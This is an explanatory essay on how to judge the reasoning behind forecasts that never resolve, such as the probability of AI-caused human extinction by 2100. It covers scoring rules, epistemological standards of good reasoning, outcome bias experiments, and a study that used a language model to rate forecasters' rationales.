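# Judging the reasoning behind forecasts that never resolve

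## Forecasts that cannot be scored and the idea of scoring their reasoning

Judgmental forecasting uses human judgment, often aided by data and models, to estimate the probabilities of future events. Governments, companies and charitable funders use it when no established statistical model covers their question. Researchers study it mainly through forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers later compare the answers with what happened.

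For some questions, that comparison never comes, or comes too late to be useful. One such question is how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction by 2100. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put it to specialists and generalists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. The first number is about eight times the second, and a government might reasonably spend very different sums depending on which it believed. It has to decide now, although the question stays open until 2100.

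One proposed workaround is to judge forecasters' written reasoning, which is available the day they make the forecast. Whether such a judgment can substitute for an accuracy score depends on what accuracy scores do and where they fail.

### How forecasts are normally scored

A question resolves when its outcome becomes known under criteria fixed beforehand. One question in ACE, a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015, was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. The criteria required representatives of all six named governments to meet at the same time in an event officially described as a resumption of the talks, and fixed the deadline to the second. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one forecaster's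 answer from 20 December 2013. The forecaster gave a 2% chance and wrote a short explanation, called a rationale, saying that time was running out and the North Korean leader had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

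Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. The talks did not resume, so the 2% forecast scored (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004. Had they resumed, it would have scored (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Some papers, including *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), use a version twice as large, which runs from 0 to 2. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

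A single Brier score is weak evidence of whether the probability was a good one. Suppose a second forecaster had put the chance of talks at 20% rather than 2%. That forecast would have scored 0.04, which is worse than 0.0004, but both forecasters correctly thought that the talks would probably not resume. The first gave that outcome a probability of 98% and the second gave it 80%, so it raises the odds in favor of the first forecast over the second by a factor of only 0.98 / 0.80, or about 1.2. An accurate probability can also get a bad score. As Karvetski and colleagues point out, events with a true probability of 10% still happen sometimes, and a forecaster who said 10% then gets a score of 0.81.

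Researchers deal with this by averaging. They distinguish forecast-level accuracy, which concerns one forecast, from forecaster-level accuracy, which is a person's average over many. For their main forecaster-level results, Karvetski and colleagues counted only people who had given rationales on at least ten questions in a season. Averages also have to account for how difficult the questions are. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes that people who forecast sport or the weather may have better Brier scores than people who forecast new social movements simply because their questions are easier.

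### Why some questions never resolve

The most familiar obstacle is the long wait for outcomes. A proper study of forecasts over ten years or more takes at least ten years to give results, and Open Philanthropy found no large set of old long-range forecasts good enough to use instead. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the ACE tournament, ran for one to six months. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier asked experts questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since questions that resolve soon may have little bearing on long-run risks, while the most relevant ones may take decades to resolve.

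Other questions depend on a condition that never occurs. The question on the six-party talks applied only if the United States did not first announce a delay in giving South Korea wartime command of its own forces. If the United States had announced a delay, forecasts for the no-delay case could not have been scored. This problem arises constantly with policy questions, because a government that asks what each of five policies would achieve will adopt one or two at most. Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters what would follow if a policy took effect immediately, and they accept that nobody can resolve such a question objectively.

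Forecasts of human extinction can also be scored only if extinction doesn't happen. If humanity still exists in 2100, a forecast of 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.4% gets 0.000016. If humanity is extinct by then, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.99, but nobody would be left to record them. Every recorded score will therefore favour the lower forecast, however well founded the higher one was.

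Vague wording makes many forecasts impossible to score even after their dates have passed. Open Philanthropy lists forecasts from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". No one can mark these right or wrong without first deciding what the words meant. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A forecast from 1980 put the number of cities with more than a million people in 2000 at 400, but researchers who tried to check it found only two sources, neither with a figure for that exact year. The foundation says most of its own forecasts about grants are also imprecise, because the things that matter most to a grant are impossible to state exactly or would take too much work to do so.

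Finally, a forecast may prompt action that prevents the event. People who commission forecasts of catastrophe hope for this, and Karger and colleagues want tournaments to aim at prevention for that reason. In an illustration with invented numbers, they imagine a 10% risk that a biological catastrophe wipes out humanity by 2100, which ordinary expert advice reduces to 8%. If the catastrophe then does not occur, the question resolves as "no" and the forecaster who said 10% receives a small penalty. But the action has changed the conditions the forecast described, so nobody can tell from the score whether the forecast was a false alarm or a useful warning.

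The question about AI and extinction has most of these problems. It concerns the distant future, nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened, and the people who ask it intend to act on the answer. Even the phrase "caused by AI" would need a careful definition.

### Why rare events defeat scoring even when they resolve

Suppose instead that there were a long series of independent questions about rare events, and every one resolved. One forecaster says 3% on each question and another says 0.4%, roughly the two medians from the XPT. If one of those probabilities is exactly right for every question, the record should eventually show which.

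Each resolved question shifts the odds between the forecasters by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. If the event occurs, the ratio is 0.03 / 0.004 = 7.5 in favour of the 3% forecaster. If it does not, the ratio is 0.996 / 0.97 = 1.027 in favour of the 0.4% forecaster. Ratios from independent questions multiply, so their logarithms add, and the expected logarithm per question measures how fast evidence accumulates.

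If 3% is right, the expected evidence per question in its favour is

0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.004) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.996) = 0.06045 − 0.02566 = 0.03479

If 0.4% is right, the expected evidence per question in its favour is

0.996 × ln(0.996 / 0.97) + 0.004 × ln(0.004 / 0.03) = 0.02635 − 0.00806 = 0.01829

Odds of 20 to 1 are a fairly modest standard of proof and correspond to ln 20 = 2.996. Dividing 2.996 by each rate gives about 86 questions if 3% is right and about 164 if 0.4% is right.

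Those are expected results, and the actual results could easily differ by chance. If 3% is right, 86 questions should produce two or three events on average. But there is a 7% chance that they produce none, and the record would then favour the wrong forecaster by nearly 10 to 1.

AI extinction by 2100 is one question, not 86. If humanity survived to 2101, someone who had given the two forecasts equal credence would raise their credence in the lower one only from 50% to 50.7%. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the XPT, likewise argues that survival in one timeline is hardly evidence either way.

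The choice of scoring rule helps a little. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score for this kind of work, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences among small probabilities, and it gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who calls an event impossible when it then occurs. The evidence totaled above is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores, so the figures of 86 and 164 already include this advantage.

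*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses a thought experiment to suggest that a track record on ordinary questions cannot make up for the missing scores. Forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every risk smaller than that, some of them enormously. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a 95% chance that F outscores G, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck swamps the difference between them. On a shared set of questions, the figure for the logarithmic score falls to something like a hundred thousand, which is still out of reach, since the ACE tournament closed 498 questions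 in four seasons. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong by a factor of ten about everything below 1%, without anyone being able to detect it.

### Scoring the reasoning instead

A reasoning score is a rating of a rationale's quality, given by people or software without knowledge of the outcome. The most developed version so far is the Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), a set of sixty reasoning patterns that Karvetski and colleagues published in June 2026. Each pattern is defined in a sentence or two. One is deriving a base rate, meaning how often an event has occurred in similar past cases. Another is reducing a complicated situation to a simple one. A language model marks each pattern in a rationale as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and a regression turns the marks into a single number. Scoring 55,463 rationales cost about $400.

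Some people want good explanations whether or not they go with accuracy. Karger and colleagues observe that a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons, or wrong while understanding the main forces at work, and that a bare probability persuades few readers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more political argument that a government that restricts people based on a probability owes them a justification, which has to come from the forecaster. These are good reasons to ask for rationales, but they give no reason to think that a forecast with a better rationale is closer to the truth. That would have to be the case for a reasoning score to replace an accuracy score.

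The proposal's central difficulty is the validation gap. People want reasoning scores for questions that never resolve, but researchers can check whether the scores correlate with accuracy only on questions that do.

For the EQMs, the gap affects how the score is built as well as how it is checked. The weight given to each pattern comes from a regression on ACE questions, which were geopolitical and stayed open for weeks or months. Karvetski and colleagues then applied the same weights to a separate set of forecasts on questions that resolved in the summer of 2025. They describe the extension to other domains as an open question, but nobody can fit weights to questions about extinction.

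### Who would use a reasoning score, and for which decisions

Funders are the most obvious users. Open Philanthropy staff include forecasts in their internal grant write-ups, and many of these forecasts are worded too loosely to score later. Policy staff receive memos that give a probability and a page of argument, often with no track record for the analyst. Tournament organisers need a way to judge explanations while the long-range questions are still open. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment notice for Tetlock's 2022 tournament on existential risks, asked teams for high-quality explanations that would move others' views in the right direction.

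These users face decisions of quite different difficulty, the easiest of which is screening. An office with forty memos may only want to set aside the ones least likely to be good, and if it discards a good one by mistake, it loses only one view among many. The EQMs suit this job best. Karvetski and colleagues found that average accuracy rose steeply across the bottom third of scores and, for single forecasts, was nearly flat above that.

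Ranking forecasters is harder because it requires a score that separates good forecasters from very good ones. An organiser might need such a score to choose the best ten people for a panel, or a funder to decide whose forecasts deserve more weight. Averaging scores over many rationales by the same person helps. But when a person has a track record, past accuracy predicts later accuracy better than the EQMs do, so the score is most useful for newcomers.

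On the extinction question, the office has to choose between two opposed camps and decide whether to plan on 3% or 0.38%. Screening out individuals who reason poorly will not settle that, since both groups presumably contain plenty of people who can write a competent rationale, and a gap between the groups' average scores might only reflect a difference in how specialists and generalists write. The other obvious methods have not settled it either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. The institute's later study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compared the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

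## Whether good reasoning can be defined without reference to accuracy

Judging a forecast's rationale requires a standard of good reasoning, and philosophers have offered two main ones. Some hold that reasoning is good when methods of its kind tend to reach the truth. Others hold that it is good when it fits the evidence and obeys the rules of logic and probability. The second standard is attractive for questions that never resolve because a judge can apply it on the day of the forecast.

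### Reliability and truth

Alvin Goldman set out the best-known truth-based theory, process reliabilism, in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that, on this theory, a belief is justified if the mental process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation often lead to false ones. Goldman didn't specify the exact share of beliefs that must be true, but it has to be well above half.

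Flawless logic can still lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore requires an inference to be conditionally reliable, which means roughly that it yields mostly true conclusions when its premises are true. The premises must also be justified. A reader of a rationale can often check the inference but may not know how the forecaster arrived at the premises.

A forecast of 2% is neither true nor false, so a share of true beliefs cannot measure it. Accuracy-based epistemology, which the philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew helped to develop, uses measures such as the Brier score instead. Its central argument links the rules of probability to accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 30% chance and gives "no catastrophe" an 80% chance, which adds up to 110%. The Brier scores of the two forecasts together are

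if it happens: (0.30 − 1)² + (0.80 − 0)² = 1.130

if it does not: (0.30 − 0)² + (0.80 − 1)² = 0.130

Taking five points off each forecast gives 25% and 75%, and the totals fall to 1.125 and 0.125. The corrected pair scores better by 0.005 whatever happens. For any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, another set obeys them and scores better in every possible outcome. This links obeying the rules to accuracy without requiring a track record, but the link is weak. Forecasts of 1% and 99% obey the rules, as do forecasts of 99% and 1%, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either pair.

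Reliabilism itself has trouble with single forecasts, because the process behind any belief can be described in many ways. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In a standard example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and concludes that there is a maple tree near his house. The process could be perception, or vision, or the sight of a maple in good light, and each has its own rate of success. A forecast of AI catastrophe could similarly count as judgmental forecasting, which has a long track record, or as forecasting of unprecedented events decades away, which has almost none. Forecasters face much the same choice when they pick a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar.

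### Evidence and coherence

Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if it rests on evidence that supports it. Two thought experiments favour this view over simple reliabilism. In the first, from Laurence BonJour, a man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. The power leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, even though the power is reliable. In the second, a demon deceives people by giving them experiences exactly like ours. Their perception is unreliable, but they seem to have the same evidence as we do, so many philosophers think their beliefs are as justified as ours. Some disagree because they think a person's evidence consists of what that person knows, and the demon's victims know less than we do.

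In a forecasting tournament, someone like Norman would write "just a feeling, 4%" and have superb Brier scores, while someone like the demon's victims would write excellent rationales from misleading evidence and do badly. The second forecaster would get the higher reasoning score, so a government that used this score to find accurate forecasters would hire the less accurate one.

Coherence norms are narrower than evidentialism. They require a person's judgments to be consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%, and two events together can't be rated more likely than either alone. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond contrasted coherence with correspondence, which is the agreement of judgments with the facts. Reliabilism is a theory of correspondence. Evidentialism lies somewhere between the two, since evidence comes from the world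 but a judge can assess it before the outcome is known.

Neither coherence nor accuracy guarantees the other. Suppose the true chance of an event is 3%. A forecaster who gives the event 3% and its opposite 98% is nearly right but incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 101%. A forecaster who gives the event 90% and its opposite 10% is coherent but badly wrong.

### What outcomes do to judges

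The best reason for a standard independent of outcomes is that people judge decisions badly once they know the outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested this.

In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Over all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

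Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision. If a space shuttle explodes, someone who doesn't know what the managers knew may reasonably suspect that they decided badly. Baron and Hershey therefore told their subjects everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. In their third experiment, a fair roulette wheel settled the gambles, so there was nothing else to know. Subjects rated the choice to turn down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at an average of 7.5, on a scale from −30 to 30, if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost. People who took the safe option also got better ratings when the gamble they had declined would have lost.

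In the fifth experiment, the outcome conflicted with the quality of the decision. Students imagined a partner choosing between two decks of cards, with the student and the partner each winning $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the make-up of the other was unknown. In one version, the partner drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. A red card from the unknown deck suggests that it contains many red cards, so a partner who had won should have stayed with it, and a partner who had lost was right to switch. Yet the students' trust shifted towards the worse decision-maker. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner decide for them and only one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

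The effect has held up in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Telling judges to disregard the outcome would probably not be enough to remove the bias. In the original study, seven of the eight students who were asked said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias anyway. In the replication, only 44 participants said outcomes should not count, and they still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

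Reasoning scores avoid outcome bias because the judges do not know the outcome. But outcome bias is a reason to ignore only the result of the decision being judged, not the results of many earlier decisions that people reached in the same way. Baron and Hershey make this point themselves with the example of someone who draws repeatedly from an unknown deck, learns how many red cards it holds, and should use that knowledge.

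### What an outcome-free standard can contain

Readers can most easily check whether the conclusion follows. If a forecaster says that catastrophe requires three steps, with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, each given the steps before it, the probability of catastrophe is 1%. A rationale that gives those numbers and concludes 5% contains a mistake anyone can find. Researchers have also built numerical consistency tests that compare a person's answers across questions.

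Most rationales contain few numbers, so a judge also needs a way to assess ordinary argument. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined existing theories into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions, including overall quality. It has three main branches:

- Cogency is the logical branch. A cogent argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it.
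- Effectiveness is the rhetorical branch. It means success in persuading the audience, and its components include clarity, credibility and emotional appeal.
- Reasonableness concerns whether the argument helps to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept. One of its components, global sufficiency, requires an adequate answer to the counterarguments that the writer could have anticipated.

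None of these definitions refers to whether the conclusion turned out to be true. Even a premise need only be "rationally worthy of being believed" to be acceptable. In the 2% forecast on the six-party talks, for instance, the short time left and the North Korean leader's attitude are both relevant premises. To be globally sufficient, the rationale would also need to explain why a sudden reversal was unlikely in the remaining days.

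A reasoning score should include the logical branch and the demand for answers to counterarguments, but leave out credibility and emotional appeal. Persuasion is no sign of truth when a reader can be persuaded of anything from 0.4% to 3%. But readers may be unable to judge the branches separately. When three annotators scored 304 arguments from debate websites, their ratings of cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. All three agreed on overall quality for only 44% of the texts. The arguments also rarely answered counterarguments, with 231 getting the lowest mark for global sufficiency and just one getting the highest. If most forecasting rationales are like these arguments, their scores for global sufficiency will differ little.

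The taxonomy has no dimension for stated uncertainty, which matters a great deal in a forecast. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, help to fill this gap. They reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards, such as pandemics and asteroid impacts, and rated the methods behind them on four criteria:

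- Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, including whether it draws on a broad range of expertise and can take in new information.
- Uncertainty is how well a method handles doubt, including whether it lets researchers quantify their confidence and helps them find their own biases.
- Accessibility is whether small research groups have the time and skill to apply the method.
- Utility is whether the results are credible and useful for setting policy.

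The criteria of rigour and uncertainty can also be used to mark rationales. Accessibility and utility mostly concern what researchers have the resources to do and what their readers want. Beard and colleagues gave individual subjective opinion, the usual basis of a forecast, low to medium marks for rigour and very low marks for uncertainty. They gave better marks on both to methods in which several experts explain their estimates and then revise them. These marks are informal judgments about methods, and Beard and colleagues could not check them against the true size of the risks.

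Beard and colleagues also recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for how probable something is and another for how confident its authors are in the finding. A forecaster could say that the risk is 3%, that the estimate rests on thin evidence, and that a particular finding would change it. They think researchers often omit such statements to protect their reputations. Admitting doubt can make an estimate seem less credible, and a clear argument gives critics something to attack. Scoring the reasoning could give forecasters an incentive to include these statements despite the risk.

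### Two forecasters with full marks

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that a new technology will cause human extinction by 2100. They have read the same history and technical reports, and they use the same two rules.

Each starts with a reference class in which extinction has never occurred and applies Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something from a record of past cases:

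probability = (events + 1) / (cases + 2)

Forecaster A counts all important new technologies and finds 994, so the starting probability is 1/996, or odds of 1 to 995. Forecaster B thinks most of those cases are irrelevant, because a plough or a telegraph could never have killed everyone. B counts only technologies that could plausibly have done worldwide harm and finds 19, so the starting probability is 1/21, or odds of 1 to 20.

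Both then consider the technical reports. They agree that findings like these are five times as likely if the technology is going to cause extinction as they are if it is not. Bayes' theorem tells them to multiply their odds by five:

A: 5 to 995, which is a probability of 0.5%

B: 5 to 20, which is a probability of 20%

Both forecasters calculate correctly from relevant premises, and each can explain why the other's reference class is less suitable. Each can also admit that the choice of class is uncertain and show how the answer would change with another one. Both would get full marks on any rubric made from the elements above, so we could not use their scores to choose between the two forecasts, even though they differ by a factor of 40.

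The accuracy argument does not help either. B gets the better Brier score if extinction occurs and A does if it doesn't, so neither scores worse in both cases.

An evidentialist might reply that a body of evidence supports only one degree of belief, so at least one of the forecasters has misread it, and a good enough judge would mark down the error. That may be true, but the judge would have to know which reference class was correct, and anyone who knew that could make the forecast without A or B.

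More evidence would normally bring the two together. If they later agreed on findings that favoured extinction by another 1,000 to 1, A would rise to 83% and B to 99.6%. Beard and colleagues note that starting probabilities therefore matter little in most science, but matter disproportionately for existential risk, where evidence is sparse. As a real example of how far careful people can differ, they cite two analyses of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity would then fail, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

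A reasoning score can still remove poor arguments. Suppose forecaster C starts from the same odds as B but counts three news stories about one technical report as three independent findings. C multiplies the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and reports 86%. A judge who notices the triple counting can reject this forecast without having a view on the right reference class. The range the government has to consider then shrinks from 0.5–86% to 0.5–20%, which is useful but hardly enough to make policy on. The rejection applies only to C's argument, since someone else could defend 86% without a mistake by starting from a higher prior.

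The marking is also useful because, once a judge has confirmed that A and B disagree only about the reference class, the government knows what to ask them about. It might still have no good way to settle that disagreement, but it would not waste months on the technical reports.

### Simple rules that look poor on paper

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists who study "ecological rationality" would object to the rubric. In their view, a rule is rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, and rules that leave out most of the available information can predict very well. With one such rule, take-the-best, a person compares two options on the most informative clue and considers other clues only if the options tie on that one. A rationale based on this rule would probably score poorly on sufficiency.

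Ignoring relevant information can make a forecast more accurate. Suppose that 10% of projects of a certain type fail, and that plenty of data support this figure. One subgroup has a true failure rate of 14%, but only ten of its projects have finished. A careful forecaster estimates the risk for the subgroup's next project from those ten, while a lazy one uses the overall rate of 10%.

The expected Brier score is the unavoidable uncertainty, 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204, plus the average squared error of the estimate. The lazy forecaster is always off by four points, so the added error is 0.04² = 0.0016 and the total is 0.1220. The careful forecaster is right on average, but an estimate from ten cases is very noisy. The added error is 0.1204 / 10 = 0.0120 and the total is 0.1324, which is worse. The careful method would need at least 76 finished projects in the subgroup to score better.

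A judge who gave marks for using specific evidence would therefore prefer the less accurate forecast, which is a good reason not to reward detail for its own sake. But a rubric can allow a simple rule if the forecaster explains why it suits the problem. The explanation can be short and still be excellent, as in "I ignored the subgroup because ten cases are too few."

The objection is also of little use for the questions that most need a reasoning score. People learn which simple rules suit an environment by trying them there and seeing the results. In the example, the cut-off of 76 depends on knowing that the subgroup differs by four points. Nobody has comparable knowledge about human extinction, so nobody can tell whether an unexplained rule of thumb is a clever shortcut or a bad guess.

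### The circularity problem

A designer can link a rubric's score to the truth by fitting the rubric to past results. The EQM weights come from such a fit. But the score then predicts accuracy from text. If forecasts with long sentences had tended to have low Brier scores, the regression would have rewarded long sentences. Arguing that a forecast is probably accurate because its reasoning is good would be circular, since "good" would already mean "like the reasoning in forecasts that were accurate".

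A designer could instead choose the criteria on principle and give each one a weight that seemed sensible. This standard would be independent of accuracy, but its only demonstrated link to truth would be the narrow argument for coherence. In the worked case, A and B satisfy every principle, yet at least one of them is far from the right probability.

The obvious compromise is to write the rubric from principles and then test it, unchanged, on questions that resolve. Because the rubric could fail this test, passing it is some evidence that the rubric tracks accuracy. The same is true of a fitted rubric if researchers test it on questions they didn't use to fit it, but neither test can include questions that never resolve.

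Agreement among people with high scores is not a good test of the score on those questions. Researchers who took the consensus of high scorers as the correct answer, and then praised the score because high scorers came close to it, would be making the same mistake as Roxanne in a case described by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has no independent reason to trust her fuel gauge. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable. Some philosophers trace her mistake to the fact that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge.

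Goldman later proposed an account of how people judge justification in practice, which also describes fairly well what a reasoning score does on such questions. People observe which ways of forming beliefs have worked in the actual world, keep a mental list of approved ones, and call a new belief justified if it came from something on the list. On Goldman's account, the demon's victims seem justified because they rely on perception, which is on our list even though it constantly fails in their world. A high score on the extinction question would likewise mean that the forecaster had reasoned in approved ways, whether or not those ways work for extinction.

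## What reasoning scores predict on questions with known outcomes

Karvetski and colleagues ran the largest test so far of a reasoning score on resolved questions, using their Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs). The scores only weakly predicted which of two forecasts was better, but they predicted fairly well which of two people forecast better on average.

### How the EQM study worked

Forecasters in the ACE tournament left 424,764 rationales, but many explained nothing. The stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues kept rationales of at least ten words on yes-or-no questions, and only the first that each person wrote on each question. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words.

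GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, received each rationale with the question, its resolution criteria and the forecast. It checked for all sixty patterns at once and found about eleven in the average rationale. The researchers dropped ten patterns because they appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. These included breaking a problem into parts and estimating each one, testing how much a statistical estimate depends on its assumptions, and stating a level of confidence at each step of an argument. A forecast about 2100 would probably need all three techniques, but the study does not show whether they are associated with accuracy.

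The researchers measured the accuracy of each forecast against a "local crowd", the median of up to eleven forecasts that other people had just made on the same question. This adjusts for how hard the question was. Suppose the crowd said 10% and a forecaster said 2%. By the Brier formula, the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.01 − 0.0004 = 0.0096 if the event doesn't happen, and loses to it by 0.9604 − 0.81 = 0.1504 if it does.

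To measure each forecaster's accuracy, the researchers averaged the person's daily Brier scores over the life of a question, compared the result with other people's scores on that question, and averaged these comparisons over a season. The sample had 1,770 records, each covering one person in one season with at least ten questions. This measure rewards people for updating their forecasts as news arrives, which their first rationales cannot show.

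The researchers combined the marks into one number using LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights on its inputs and sets the least useful weights to zero. It kept 19 of the 50 remaining patterns for single forecasts and 20 for forecasters. For single forecasts, they split the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four and scored the fifth, then repeated this until they had scored every group, so that no forecast was scored with weights fitted to its own question. For forecasters, they split the 1,770 records instead, so the same questions could appear on both sides of the split. This is a weaker safeguard, although a later test on a separate dataset removed the overlap.

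The choice of language model made little difference. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the marking, the correlation with accuracy fell slightly for single forecasts and rose slightly for forecasters. Whether the model marked the patterns separately or together mattered more. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about each pattern separately, it marked 497 of a sample of 500 rationales as clearly inconsistent with their own forecasts. It did not do this when it marked all the patterns together. Anyone who adapts the EQMs by using only a few of the patterns would therefore need to test the new version from scratch.

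### How well the scores predict accuracy

The combined EQM score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with the overall accuracy of forecasters. Older methods of text analysis reached only 0.06 and 0.39 on the same rationales. They used 122 features, most of which counted words in psychological categories such as emotion or certainty. One of the stronger features came from a program that detects comparisons with similar past cases, which Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues had developed earlier in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022).

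Two results make it less likely that the fitted weights reward something irrelevant. The researchers had written down in advance whether they expected each pattern to correlate with higher or lower accuracy, and they were right about 34 of the 36 patterns that showed a clear correlation at the forecaster level. A rationale's length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast.

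Correlations are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them into choices between two items. Suppose a reader compares two rationales and picks the forecast with the better score. If scores and accuracy follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), the chance that the reader picks the more accurate forecast is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. This follows from a formula in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) for Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a bivariate normal distribution, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(r). The two shares add up to 1, so the share in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2, which gives the expression above.

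| Score | What it is used to compare | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older text analysis | Single forecasts | 0.06 | 52% |
| EQMs | Single forecasts | 0.19 | 56% |
| Older text analysis | Forecasters | 0.39 | 63% |
| EQMs | Forecasters | 0.51 | 67% |
| EQMs, with weights from the season before | Forecasters | 0.55 | 69% |
| Accuracy in the season before | Forecasters | 0.70 | 75% |

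A coin toss would give 50%, so 56% is a small improvement. But even a perfect judge of forecasts would fall well short of 100%, because luck affects which forecast gets the better Brier score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 40%, and one forecaster says 40% while another says 60%. The first forecast is better, but it gets the worse score whenever the event happens, which is 40% of the time. A judge who always picked the better forecast would seem right in only 60% of such cases. Averaging over many questions removes much of this luck, which helps explain why every method looks better at comparing forecasters than at comparing individual forecasts.

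The last two rows of the table come from a test that followed people from one season to the next, with 990 records. Past accuracy predicted forecaster-level accuracy best, with a mean correlation of 0.70 over three pairs of seasons, against 0.55 for the EQMs. The 0.55 probably overstates how well the EQMs predict accuracy. The researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions that the person had answered, and they gave the EQM regression the number of questions as an extra input. Some of the correlation may therefore come from how active people were, not how they reasoned. A count of how often people forecast on each question gave a correlation of 0.52 on its own.

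For single forecasts, the EQMs did slightly better than past accuracy, at 0.16 against 0.13. Unlike a track record, which is the same for all of a forecaster's forecasts, a rationale contains information about the particular forecast. Both numbers are low, and the gap between them amounts to about one extra correct choice in a hundred.

### Better at finding bad forecasts than good ones

The percentages in the table are averages over all pairs, but the EQMs work much better on some pairs than on others. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by EQM score. Within the bottom third, average accuracy relative to the local crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third-lowest. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the top third. A very low score is therefore a warning sign. When both rationales have decent scores, the difference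 between their scores means very little, and the chance of picking the better forecast must be closer to 50% than to 56%.

This pattern makes reasoning scores useful for screening. The average forecast in the study had a Brier score a little over 0.04 worse than the local crowd's. Discarding the third with the lowest reasoning scores would have reduced that gap to about 0.02 to 0.03, but it would also have removed many good forecasts. Under the same normal approximation, a correlation of 0.19 implies that about 42% of the discarded forecasts would have been more accurate than the median forecast, compared with 50% if they had been discarded at random.

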